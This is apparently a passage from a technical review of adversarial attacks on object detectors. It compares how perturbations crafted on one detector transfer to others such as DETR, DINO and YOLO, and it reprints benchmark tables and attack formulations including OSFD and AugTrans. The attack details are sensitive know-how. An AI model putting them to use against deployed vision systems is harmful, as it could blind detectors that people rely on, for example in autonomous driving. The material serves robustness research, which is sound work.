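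DINO's score drops the least, whichever loss is used to craft the patches. It is the only target with a Swin backbone, while the other four use ResNet-50, like the usual DETR. That fits the shared-backbone explanation, but DINO also has a different training method and the highest clean score of the five. Testing the same patches on a DINO with ResNet-50 would show how much of its resistance comes from Swin.

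## A 2026 benchmark with seven target detectors

If set-based decoding protects a detector, DETR should resist perturbations crafted on detectors without it. Nazeri and colleagues tested transfer only in the opposite direction, from DETR to Faster R-CNN. Winter and colleagues crafted perturbations on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN and tested them on seven detectors, including DETR and DINO.

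All seven detectors were trained on COCO and tested on images from PASCAL VOC 2007. FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DETR use a ResNet-50 backbone with different heads. YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) and YOLOX (CSPNet) also have convolutional backbones, while Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) and DINO (the much larger Swin-L) have transformer backbones.

The benchmark covers the OSFD, CAA, EBAD and PhantomSponges attacks. It leaves out TOG and AFOG, which had done poorly in the simpler tests described earlier.

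### How OSFD distorts features

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), Ding, Chen and colleagues introduced OSFD, an attack on the backbone's feature maps. They reasoned that heads vary a lot between detectors but backbones are often similar, and many detectors use some version of ResNet. Feature maps tend to have high values where there is an object. OSFD lowers these values and raises those around them, so the head misses the object and often reports false boxes nearby.

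The attack maximises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OSFD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\left(F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

x is the clean image and x̃ is the altered one. F_ij is the j-th of the N_i feature values at stage i of the backbone, T is a random transformation of the image, and k is 3 in all the experiments. The loss contains no class scores, boxes or objectness.

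Suppose a feature value on a dog is 1 in the clean image. The loss uses the squared difference between the altered image's value and three times the clean value, or 3. The altered value starts near 1, so the attack increases the difference by lowering the value further below 3.

At a position next to the dog, the clean value might be 0.1, which makes the comparison value 0.3. If T has rotated or enlarged the image so that the edge of the dog now covers this position, the altered value might be 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the attack pushes it up. Without T, nearly every value would start below its comparison value, and the attack would only suppress features.

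T rotates the image by up to 7 degrees, enlarges it by up to 10% and blurs it. It centres the rotation near an object or the middle of the image, so the attacker needs the objects' positions. OSFD takes 200 steps within an L∞ budget of 5 on the 0–255 scale. It also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, a common way to improve transfer.

### OSFD's original transfer tests

Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 VOC photographs, which they scaled to 800×800 pixels. The table shows perturbations crafted on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. VFNet is an anchor-free detector similar to FCOS, and YOLOF is a one-stage detector that uses a single feature map. Scores are COCO averages over IoU thresholds, with the relative drop in brackets:

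| Target | Backbone | Clean | TOG | OSFD without T | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.024 (96%) | 0.029 (95%) | 0.001 (>99%) |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.662 | 0.038 (94%) | 0.046 (93%) | 0.001 (>99%) |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 0.591 | 0.032 (95%) | 0.032 (95%) | 0.001 (>99%) |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 0.623 | 0.058 (91%) | 0.055 (91%) | 0.004 (99%) |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.521 | 0.173 (67%) | 0.302 (42%) | 0.049 (91%) |
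| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.656 | 0.254 (61%) | 0.403 (39%) | 0.077 (88%) |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 0.717 | 0.336 (53%) | 0.501 (30%) | 0.144 (80%) |

The column without T separates the backbones most clearly. The four ResNet-50 detectors lose 91% to 95%, although one of them is DETR and none is two-stage. Mask R-CNN, the only target with the source's two-stage design, loses 39%. The random transformations add little for the ResNet-50 targets, which already lose over 90% without them, but more than double the damage to the other three. Rotation contributes the most. Removing it alone raised the average score of the seven targets from 0.039 to 0.062, while removing the resizing raised it to 0.048 and removing the blur raised it to 0.046.

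The same split appears with TOG, which attacks the detector's outputs. In another test, TOG perturbations crafted on VFNet removed 93% from DETR and 82% from FCOS. All three detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, but only FCOS has a head much like VFNet's. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones have similar weaknesses even when the heads differ.

These TOG results are far stronger than those of Chow and colleagues, whose perturbations from Faster R-CNN reduced other detectors' performance by at most 5%. Ding and colleagues ran 200 steps instead of 10 and added momentum and random resizing, all within a smaller L∞ budget. They also used ResNet instead of VGG-16 and scaled every image to the same size. The comparison doesn't show which change mattered most, but Faster R-CNN is evidently not always a poor source.

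Perturbations can transfer strongly between detectors that don't share a backbone. OSFD perturbations crafted on YOLOv3 lowered the scores of the other seven detectors by 74% to 84%, though none of them uses YOLOv3's backbone, Darknet-53. Those crafted on the Mask R-CNN with Swin lowered scores by 84% to 95%, including 95% for DETR.

### CAA and EBAD

CAA and EBAD are designed to make a detector give one object a label the attacker chooses. Both compute the perturbation from the training losses of several source detectors at once, so, unlike OSFD, they depend on those detectors' heads.

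*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAA, which also changes how the detector labels the objects around the chosen one. For example, to make a detector label a bird as a table, CAA may also try to make it label a second bird as a chair and detect another chair where there is none, because tables and chairs often appear together in photographs. CAA adds these extra changes one at a time and checks after each whether the target detector reports a table. It sees only the target's final labels and boxes, and uses them only to decide when to stop.

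With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as sources and a budget of 10, CAA fooled DETR on 20.2% of VOC images. It succeeded on 9.6% when it changed only the chosen object and on 17.4% when it also gave the helper objects random labels, so most of the improvement from adding helpers didn't require a plausible scene. CAA fooled Deformable DETR on 39.2% of the images, which tied for the highest rate among the six targets, while DETR had the lowest. The two DETR-style detectors evidently don't share a resistance to this attack.

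Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced EBAD in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. They found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an attack that adds the two losses mostly attacks YOLOv3. EBAD instead weights each loss by the inverse of its starting value, which gives every source the same initial influence. It then generates a perturbation, queries the target detector for its loss, adjusts one of the weights and tries again.

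EBAD uses the target's loss, so it is more than a transfer attack. On VOC with a budget of 10, balancing the weights gave a success rate of 12.2% on DETR, and five queries raised it to 29.0%. The queries raised the rates on the other four targets from 27–36% to 47–57%. Adding FCOS, Grid R-CNN and SSD as sources raised the success rate on DETR to 53.2%, even though none of these is DETR-style.

Winter and colleagues avoided the query problem by having EBAD query YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, which it already used as source models. EBAD's results on the other five detectors therefore measure only transfer.

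### The seven targets grouped by backbone

The next table gives the benchmark's results as relative drops in mAP, with rows regrouped by backbone. Bold figures are white-box results. CAA and EBAD use both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as sources, and the EBAD columns show which of the two it queried. PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern, generated with YOLOv3, to every image in order to flood NMS with false objects.

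| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | EBAD, Faster R-CNN | EBAD, YOLOv3 | CAA, ε = 30 | CAA, ε = 10 | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 88.7% | 36.0% | 39.0% | 41.2% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | **95.7%** | 90.7% | 89.8% | **67.1%** | **72.5%** | **95.7%** | **89.0%** | 17.2% |
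| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 93.4% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 47.4% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 70.4% | **91.3%** | 67.3% | **69.3%** | **74.5%** | **92.1%** | **83.8%** | **16.0%** |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 70.2% | 84.3% | 76.1% | 10.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 77.6% | 85.5% | **99.4%** | 16.7% | 17.1% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 15.4% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

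OSFD perturbations crafted on Faster R-CNN remove 93% to 97% of the detection accuracy of the ResNet-50 detectors, regardless of their heads. FCOS loses slightly more than Faster R-CNN itself. YOLOv3 and YOLOX, which use other convolutional backbones, lose about 70%. Mask R-CNN loses 78%; it shares Faster R-CNN's RPN and two-stage design but has a Swin-T backbone. Changing the backbone therefore weakens the attack more than changing the head.

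The OSFD results can't settle the question about heads, because OSFD attacks only backbone features, and enough damage to those will make any head that uses similar features fail. CAA and EBAD are a better test because their gradients pass through the heads of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Under these attacks, FCOS and DETR still lose two to six times as much as Mask R-CNN and YOLOX. DETR loses more than FCOS in all four columns, even though FCOS, unlike DETR, has a dense head like YOLOv3's.

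This contradicts the prediction that DETR should resist perturbations crafted on other families even when the detectors share a ResNet-50 backbone. The low attack success rates against DETR in the EBAD paper may not support that prediction, because they count only cases where the detector reports the label the attacker chose. A perturbation might make DETR miss the original object or give it a different wrong label, which would lower its mAP without counting as a success.

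The PhantomSponges results give little support to an NMS-based explanation. DETR has no NMS to flood, yet it loses 18%, slightly more than YOLOv3, the model used to generate the pattern. Some of this damage could come from the size of the perturbation alone, since it changes individual pixels by up to about 90 and the benchmark has no random-noise control.

OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3 damage YOLOX, Mask R-CNN and DINO more than those made on Faster R-CNN do, although neither source shares a backbone with any of these targets. YOLOX is usually trained from scratch but still loses 84% to the YOLOv3 perturbations, so transfer doesn't require shared pretrained weights.

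### Do attacks fail on transformer-based detectors?

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The results support this for DINO but not for the original DETR. DINO loses less than 5% of its mAP under CAA and EBAD and at most 40% under OSFD. DETR, which has a transformer encoder and decoder, loses 89% to 93% under OSFD, more than the fully convolutional YOLOX.

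A transformer backbone doesn't guarantee resistance either. Mask R-CNN with Swin-T loses 78% to 86% when OSFD uses a convolutional source. It loses little to CAA and EBAD, but YOLOX, which has no transformer, loses even less.

DETR and DINO differ in many ways besides their decoders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DINO*, kept DETR's one-to-one matching but changed much of the rest. The table also includes details of the backbones:

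| | DETR in the benchmark | DINO in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone type | ResNet-50, convolutional | Swin-L, transformer |
| Backbone size | About 25 million weights | About 200 million weights |
| Usual pretraining | ImageNet-1K, about 1.3 million images | ImageNet-22K, about 14 million images |
| Feature maps used | Last one only | Several resolutions |
| Encoder attention | Every position | A few sampled points |
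| Starting boxes for queries | Learned, the same for every image | Chosen from the encoder's output for each image |
| Extra training task | None | Recovering objects from distorted boxes |
| Clean mAP | 80.3 | 89.6 |

The pretraining row describes common practice. The detrex *Model Zoo*, a catalogue of trained DETR-style detectors, lists ImageNet-1K pretraining for DINO with ResNet-50 and ImageNet-22K pretraining for DINO with Swin-L. ImageNet-22K has more classes and more images, so a Swin-L pretrained on it may rely on rather different features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

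Some of these differences probably don't explain much. FCOS also uses several feature maps, yet it loses up to 97%. DINO's extra training task teaches the decoder to recover objects from slightly distorted copies of the true boxes and to predict "no object" for heavily distorted ones. The task distorts box coordinates, not pixels, so there is no obvious reason for it to protect the backbone from a perturbed image.

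The decoder is also unlikely to be the only cause, because DINO with ResNet-50 lost 64% to 75% when Jayasundara and colleagues tested it with perturbations made on DETR. Their result can't be compared directly with the benchmark's 15%, because they used a DETR-style source model and different attacks.

Switching the OSFD source from Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 to Mask R-CNN with Swin-T raises DINO's loss from 15% to 40%. The same switch lowers the losses of FCOS and DETR and raises YOLOX's by only six points. Both sources are two-stage detectors, so DINO's larger loss plausibly comes from features that Swin-T shares with DINO's Swin-L backbone. DINO still loses less than half as much as DETR, so sharing a backbone type with the source doesn't make it an easy target.

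Clean accuracy is another possible explanation. When OSFD perturbations are crafted on YOLOv3, the lower the clean mAP of the other six detectors, the more they lose, from FCOS with the largest drop to DINO with the smallest. But YOLOv3 doesn't fit this pattern as a target. It has the lowest clean mAP of the seven, yet it loses only 67% to 70% to OSFD from the other two sources, less than any ResNet-50 detector does. YOLOX and DINO also differ by only two points on clean images, but they lose 84% and 27% to the YOLOv3 perturbations. Accuracy may still matter, because mAP at a single IoU threshold can hide differences between very accurate detectors.

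The benchmark doesn't include DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone or DETR with Swin-L. Winter and colleagues also didn't use any DETR-style detector as a source, partly because the code for these attacks relies on older software that lacks the newer detectors. They therefore never tested DINO against a perturbation from its own family, although they tested Faster R-CNN against one from Mask R-CNN. White-box AFOG attacks, described earlier, removed 87% of the mAP of DINO with Swin-L, so the benchmark shows only that DINO resists these particular transferred perturbations.

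### Unequal perturbation sizes

The attacks change the images by different amounts, which complicates comparisons between the columns. In the next table, L2 distance measures the total change, and LPIPS measures how much two images differ in the features computed by a network trained to classify photographs. Winter and colleagues found that perturbations were hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and visible above 0.3.

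| Attack | Largest pixel change | L2 distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | 7 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

Larger perturbations don't explain OSFD's lead. EBAD changes the images more than OSFD by all three measures, but it lowers DETR's mAP by about half, while OSFD lowers it by about 90%.

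The L2 figures for OSFD are probably too high. VOC photographs are at most 500 pixels on each side, and changing every colour value in a 500×500 image by 7 gives an L2 distance of only about 6,100. Winter and colleagues measured the largest pixel change at the attack's own working size, but resized the images back before measuring L2 and LPIPS, which probably blurred the photographs and raised both measures.

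The paper doesn't report the size of the OSFD perturbations from Mask R-CNN. If they were larger than those from Faster R-CNN, this could explain part of the increase in DINO's loss, although it would be odd for larger perturbations to do less damage to FCOS and DETR.

The benchmark also measures localisation and classification separately, but the table of these results has identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. The figures probably belong to FCOS, because the clean localisation score is slightly above the clean mAP in every other row but five points below it for Mask R-CNN. The mAP table has no duplicated rows, so it is the safer basis for comparing backbones.

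### The effect of training alone

Winter and colleagues also retrained some of the detectors to defend them, which shows how much transfer can change when the head and backbone stay the same. They seem to have tested the retrained detectors on perturbations crafted on their original versions.

Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on ordinary VOC photographs left its clean mAP at 75.8 but reduced its mAP loss at ε = 30 from 75% to 57% under EBAD and from 92% to 77% under CAA. Winter and colleagues attribute these reductions to a closer match between the training and test photographs. The loss under OSFD perturbations from YOLOv3 fell only from 91% to 89%, perhaps because fine-tuning changes the backbone's features less than it changes the final class scores.

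Training on attacked images had a much larger effect. A YOLOv3 trained on OSFD images lost only 6% to OSFD perturbations crafted on the original YOLOv3, and its clean mAP fell by just 2.3 points. A YOLOv3 trained only on CAA images, which hadn't seen OSFD in training, lost 27% to the same perturbations, as much as DINO did. An attacker who crafted new perturbations on a retrained detector would probably do more damage.

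## Same detection head, different backbone

DINO resisted transferred perturbations in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, but the cause could be either its decoder or its large Swin-L backbone. Testing DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone helps separate these explanations, because it changes the backbone and keeps the decoder.

### DINO with a ResNet-50

Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between detectors with the same head but different backbones in *AugTrans*. They crafted perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, using 160 steps and an L∞ budget of 5 on the 0–255 scale. Their attack raises Faster R-CNN's whole training loss, including the RPN's terms, so the gradient passes through the head as well as the backbone.

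To improve transfer, AugTrans averages the gradient at each step over ten randomly altered copies of the image. The alterations include rotation, noise and an enlargement that depends on the objects in the image:

$$s = 1 + r\rho$$

Here s is the scale factor, r is the average height of the three largest objects as a share of the image's height, and ρ is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. The image grows by 10% to 25% if those objects average half its height, and by 2% to 5% if they average a tenth. The same formula sets the change in width.

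The table gives COCO averages over IoU thresholds. The drops for DINO assume a clean score of 49.2, which Yahn measured for DINO with ResNet-50. The last column uses the source detector's predicted boxes instead of the labelled ones.

| Target | Clean | Best earlier attack | AugTrans | AugTrans, predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 32.6 | 8.6 (74%) | 2.06 (94%) | 1.93 (94%) |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.5 | 9.9 (77%) | 2.8 (93%) | 2.42 (94%) |
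| DINO, ResNet-50 | about 49.2 | 15.1 (about 69%) | 5.4 (about 89%) | 6.26 (about 87%) |

DINO's decoder gives it little protection here. Its score falls almost as much as DETR's, and even the earlier attack removes more than two thirds of it.

The contrast with the benchmark is large. OSFD perturbations generated on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, also with a budget of 5, removed only 15% from DINO with Swin-L. The two experiments used different attacks, test images and IoU thresholds, but both attacks removed 93% from DETR, so a difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain why one DINO lost 89% and the other 15%.

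Some of the other results in *AugTrans* are less reliable. Pandey and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and two of their ablations are inconsistent. In one, the attack without its special transformations lowers YOLOv5s's score to 13.2. The other uses a baseline of 32.6, which is YOLOv5s's clean score.

They also changed the source's backbone while keeping its two-stage design. On PASCAL VOC, perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered YOLOv5s's score from 50.2 to 8.2, and those from a Faster R-CNN with the much smaller MobileNetV3 lowered it to 8.1. If these figures are right, the source's backbone made almost no difference to this target. But they may be wrong, because YOLOv5s's score under the rival attack is also the same for both sources, at 18.0, which would be quite a coincidence.

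Transfer can also differ widely between versions of the same detector design. Perturbations from the MobileNetV3 source left one Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone at 16.1 and a later version with the same backbone at 30.2. The later version probably had a higher clean score, which may explain part of the gap.

In another ablation, removing the RPN's objectness loss weakened the attack on YOLOv5s more than removing the classification or box loss did. The full attack lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 75%, compared with 47% without the objectness loss. YOLOv5s has no RPN, so this loss must help by changing something the two detectors share, most likely the features their backbones compute. In the TransRPN experiments, however, adding an objectness loss to a feature loss weakened transfer. An objectness loss may help transfer when the attack has no direct loss on the features and weaken it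 when it does.

### Older attacks on DETR and a Swin detector

Yahn reprints results for five older attacks on DETR and on a detector with a Swin backbone, all with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. DAG, RAP, UEA and the relevance attack RAD appeared in earlier sections. GHFD is a 2024 attack on a detector's features at several depths.

Yahn's table gives neither the head nor the clean score of the Swin detector, so its relative drops are unknown. It is still possible to calculate what its clean score would have to be for it to have lost the same share as DETR:

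| Attack | DETR, ResNet-50 | Swin detector | Clean Swin score needed for an equal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 28.6 (32%) | 50.7 | 75 |
| UEA | 28.5 (32%) | 50.7 | 75 |
| RAD | 27.2 (35%) | 47.2 | 73 |
| RAP | 24.7 (41%) | 49.5 | 84 |
| GHFD | 12.7 (70%) | 42.3 | 140 |

The drops for DETR assume a clean score of 42.1. The most accurate of Yahn's twelve detectors scores 62.9 on COCO, so a clean score of 73 or more isn't plausible for the Swin detector, and 140 is impossible. The Swin detector therefore lost a smaller share of its clean score than DETR did under every attack. If that clean score was between 50.7 and 62.9, GHFD reduced it by 17% to 33%.

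This is weaker evidence for the backbone than the comparison of the two DINOs, because the heads may differ too. Much of the damage from DAG and UEA could also simply be the effect of adding noise with a budget of 16, whatever the source detector. The two attacks leave almost identical scores on both targets, although UEA transferred far better than DAG in the tests by Chow and colleagues.

### Changing backbones in 26 detectors

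Nguyen and colleagues provide comparisons in which the head design stays the same. They used EBAD with a budget of 10 to craft perturbations on different groups of source detectors, then tested the perturbations on 26 detectors with all 5,000 COCO validation images. During crafting, EBAD queried a RetinaNet with ResNet-50.

The table shows relative drops at an IoU of 0.5 for some of these detectors, with sources in bold. GLIP and Grounding DINO also learn from text paired with images. GLIP has a dense head, while Grounding DINO has a decoder based on DINO's.

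| Target | Backbone | Random noise | Sources: Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) and YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | Sources: YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) and GLIP (Swin-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.9% | **27.7%** | 13.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 2.8% | **21.6%** | **16.1%** |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNetV2 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
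| FCOS | ResNet-101 | 4.8% | 14.7% | 11.5% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 3.3% | 7.1% | **12.9%** |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.9% | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 4.9% |

In attacks built on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, DETR shares only a backbone with Faster R-CNN and loses 16.6%, while the MobileNetV2 version of YOLOv3 shares only a head with the original YOLOv3 and loses 7.0%. This seems to suggest that a shared backbone helps attacks transfer more than a shared head does. However, random noise also hurts DETR more than twice as much as it hurts the MobileNetV2 version, and the attack does about three times as much damage as noise to both detectors. The MobileNetV2 version may just be less sensitive to small pixel changes of any kind, perhaps because it usually shrinks its input.

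Having exactly the same backbone as a source isn't always a disadvantage. FCOS loses less with ResNet-50, which matches the source, than with ResNet-101.

When GLIP replaces Faster R-CNN as the source, the loss for Grounding DINO with Swin-T, which has the same type and size of backbone as GLIP but a different head, rises from 5.8% to 8.0%. The loss for GLIP with Swin-L, which has the source's head design but a larger backbone, rises only from 4.3% to 4.8%. The losses for all four versions of RTMDet, a convolutional one-stage detector, fall slightly, so the new perturbations aren't simply stronger. Matching the backbone appears to help more than matching the head, although these are differences of one or two percentage points.

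A larger Swin backbone also makes GLIP less sensitive to random noise. The attack does about 2.2 times as much damage as random noise to both the Swin-T and Swin-L versions. Part of a large backbone's apparent resistance to transferred perturbations may therefore be a general tolerance of pixel changes.

In a smaller experiment on 500 images, Nguyen and colleagues crafted perturbations on one source at a time and allowed EBAD to query the target, so the results aren't pure transfer. The detectors again included two YOLOv3s, with Darknet-53 and MobileNet backbones:

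| Target | Its own perturbations | From the other YOLOv3 | From the other five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% to 6.0% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.4% | 7.6% | 3.0% to 4.6% |

Attacks on each YOLOv3 model transferred best from the other YOLOv3, which has the same detection head but a different backbone. Sharing a head therefore seems to help transfer a little, but changing the backbone still removed most of the attack's effect.

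Keeping the backbone and changing the head gave mixed results. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both use ResNet-50, and perturbations crafted on Faster R-CNN removed 19.1% from RetinaNet, compared with 27.4% for RetinaNet's own. FCOS and DETR also use ResNet-50 but lost less than 9% to perturbations from any other detector. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone generally helps but doesn't guarantee a large drop. The DETR result is weak evidence either way because this attack barely works on DETR, where perturbations crafted on DETR itself removed only 8.0%.

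Patch attacks add little to this comparison. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained patches on different combinations of YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was about 29 when it was included in training and about 34 when it was left out, compared with 46 for a plain white patch. The patches clearly transfer from one-stage detectors to a two-stage detector, but the paper doesn't name the backbones.

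### How one distortion can break several heads

A simple model shows why a shared backbone could matter more than the head. If g is the backbone and h is the head, the detector's output is h(g(x)). A small perturbation δ changes the features by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how each feature responds to each pixel. The gradient that the attacker follows is then:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J^{\top}\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}, \qquad z = g(x)$$

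The head determines the second factor, which measures how the loss responds to each feature. The backbone determines J, so two detectors with the same backbone have the same J even if their heads differ.

Suppose a backbone has two features. It amplifies one pixel pattern tenfold into the first feature and passes another into the second feature without amplifying it. If one head's loss rises with both features, and another's rises with the first but falls with the second, their gradients at the features could be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. After passing back through the backbone, the gradients become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.98), so attacks on both heads mostly use the pattern that the backbone amplifies.

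If the target's backbone amplifies the second pattern tenfold instead of the first, the perturbation made with (10, 1) changes its features only about a seventh as much as it changes the original backbone's. Even if the two detection heads are identical, the target's head receives features that are much less distorted.

Real backbones are far more complex than this model, which also assumes that both heads depend on the amplified feature in the same direction. If amplifying the feature raised one head's loss but lowered the other's, the perturbation would help the second detector. Heads trained to find the same objects probably depend on most of the strong features in the same direction, since these features best indicate whether an object is there.

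Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained backbone only partly, so two detectors with a ResNet-50 should still amplify many of the same patterns.

Transfer between unrelated backbones requires another explanation. Pandey and colleagues explain it with "non-robust features", patterns that help a network predict the right label but that small pixel changes can disrupt. The patterns come from the training images, so different networks can learn to rely on the same ones. This could be why perturbations from a ResNet-50 lower YOLOv5s's performance by 94%. Averaging over many altered copies of an image may help by discarding patterns that only work on the source's exact pixel grid.

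In one of their example images, a photograph of chairs, the same perturbation made Faster R-CNN report 47 boxes and SSD report none. Maps of the areas that contributed most to the detections became much more scattered for both detectors. The head may therefore determine how a detector fails more than whether it fails.

Convolutional and transformer backbones process pixels differently, starting in the first layers. A convolutional layer in ResNet-50 combines values within small neighbourhoods, using the same fixed weights everywhere in the image. Swin divides the image into patches of 4×4 pixels, then combines information from patches within larger windows, using attention weights that depend on the patches' content. A pattern that a particular filter in ResNet-50 amplifies may therefore have little effect on Swin.

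In DETR and in DINO with ResNet-50, by contrast, the transformer comes after the convolutional backbone, so a perturbation crafted on another ResNet-50 distorts the features before they reach the encoder and decoder. Yahn groups DETR with Swin detectors as "transformer-based", which hides this difference.

It is less certain how different the two types of backbone are. Pandey and colleagues cite research suggesting that vision transformers and convolutional networks have distinct weaknesses, but also research suggesting that they learn similar intermediate features.

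### Hardening the backbone before adding a head

Defences provide a separate test of where the weakness lies. If it is largely in the backbone, a robust backbone should produce a robust detector even when paired with different heads.

In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) used backbones from classifiers pretrained on adversarial images. They attached the heads of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the DETR-style DN-DETR to ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional backbone. They then trained the complete detectors on adversarial images as well.

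One study found that adversarial pretraining of the backbone was essential for a robust detector. Detectors with these backbones resisted attacks much better than earlier defended detectors, without any change to the design of their heads. The backbone learned this robustness by classifying whole images before it was part of a detector, so the benefit can't depend on proposals, anchors or object queries.

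This result supports the backbone explanation only indirectly, because a robust backbone could protect every head even if perturbations transferred poorly between ordinary detectors with the same backbone. Both backbones are also convolutional, so the experiment can't show whether transformer backbones are harder to attack.

### Type, size and pretraining

Swin-L differs from ResNet-50 in type, size and pretraining data, and any of these differences could have reduced DINO's loss from 89% to 15%.

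Pretraining data may matter for two reasons. More images could make the features more robust in general, and different images could make them less like the source detector's. In an experiment described by Bayer and colleagues, Staff and colleagues used TOG to attack detectors trained on different sets of images. The attack transferred better between detectors whose training data overlapped more. A Faster R-CNN and a DINO that both use ResNet-50 normally share their ImageNet pretraining images as well as COCO, while Swin-L has also learned from millions of other photographs.

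Nguyen and colleagues also mention architecture, training strategy and larger or different datasets as possible reasons why newer detectors lose less. They compare GLIP with a Swin-T backbone to GLIP with a larger backbone of the same type, Swin-L, and the larger one still loses less. However, the published Swin-L version was also trained on more image and text data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

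Transformer backbones have no comparable advantage under direct attack. Yahn attacked the DINO head on seven backbones with full access to each detector, and AFOG removed between 80% and 93% of mAP. The detectors with ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin-L, a transformer, are the closest match in size, at 219 million and 217 million weights, and lost 93% and 87%. A large transformer backbone is therefore easy to attack directly, and its resistance to transferred perturbations probably comes mostly from being unlike the source. Crafting perturbations on each of Yahn's seven detectors and testing them on the other six would measure this much better than the existing comparisons.

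Swin-T allows a rough estimate of the effect of backbone type because it is close in size to ResNet-50, with about 28 million weights compared with 25 million. Engineers also often pretrain both on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, Mask R-CNN with Swin-T lost 78% to OSFD perturbations from a ResNet-50 source, far more than DINO with Swin-L did. But under CAA and EBAD, the same detector lost much less than FCOS and DETR, so the protection a backbone type provides seems to depend on the attack.

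Backbone similarity can't fully explain how well perturbations transfer. Faster R-CNN and SSD512 both used VGG-16, yet perturbations transferred well between them in only one direction. PGD perturbations from DETR with ResNet-50 degraded DETR with ResNet-101 more than they degraded Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. The quality of the source detector, the way each head combines the backbone's feature maps, and the training recipe could all contribute to these differences.
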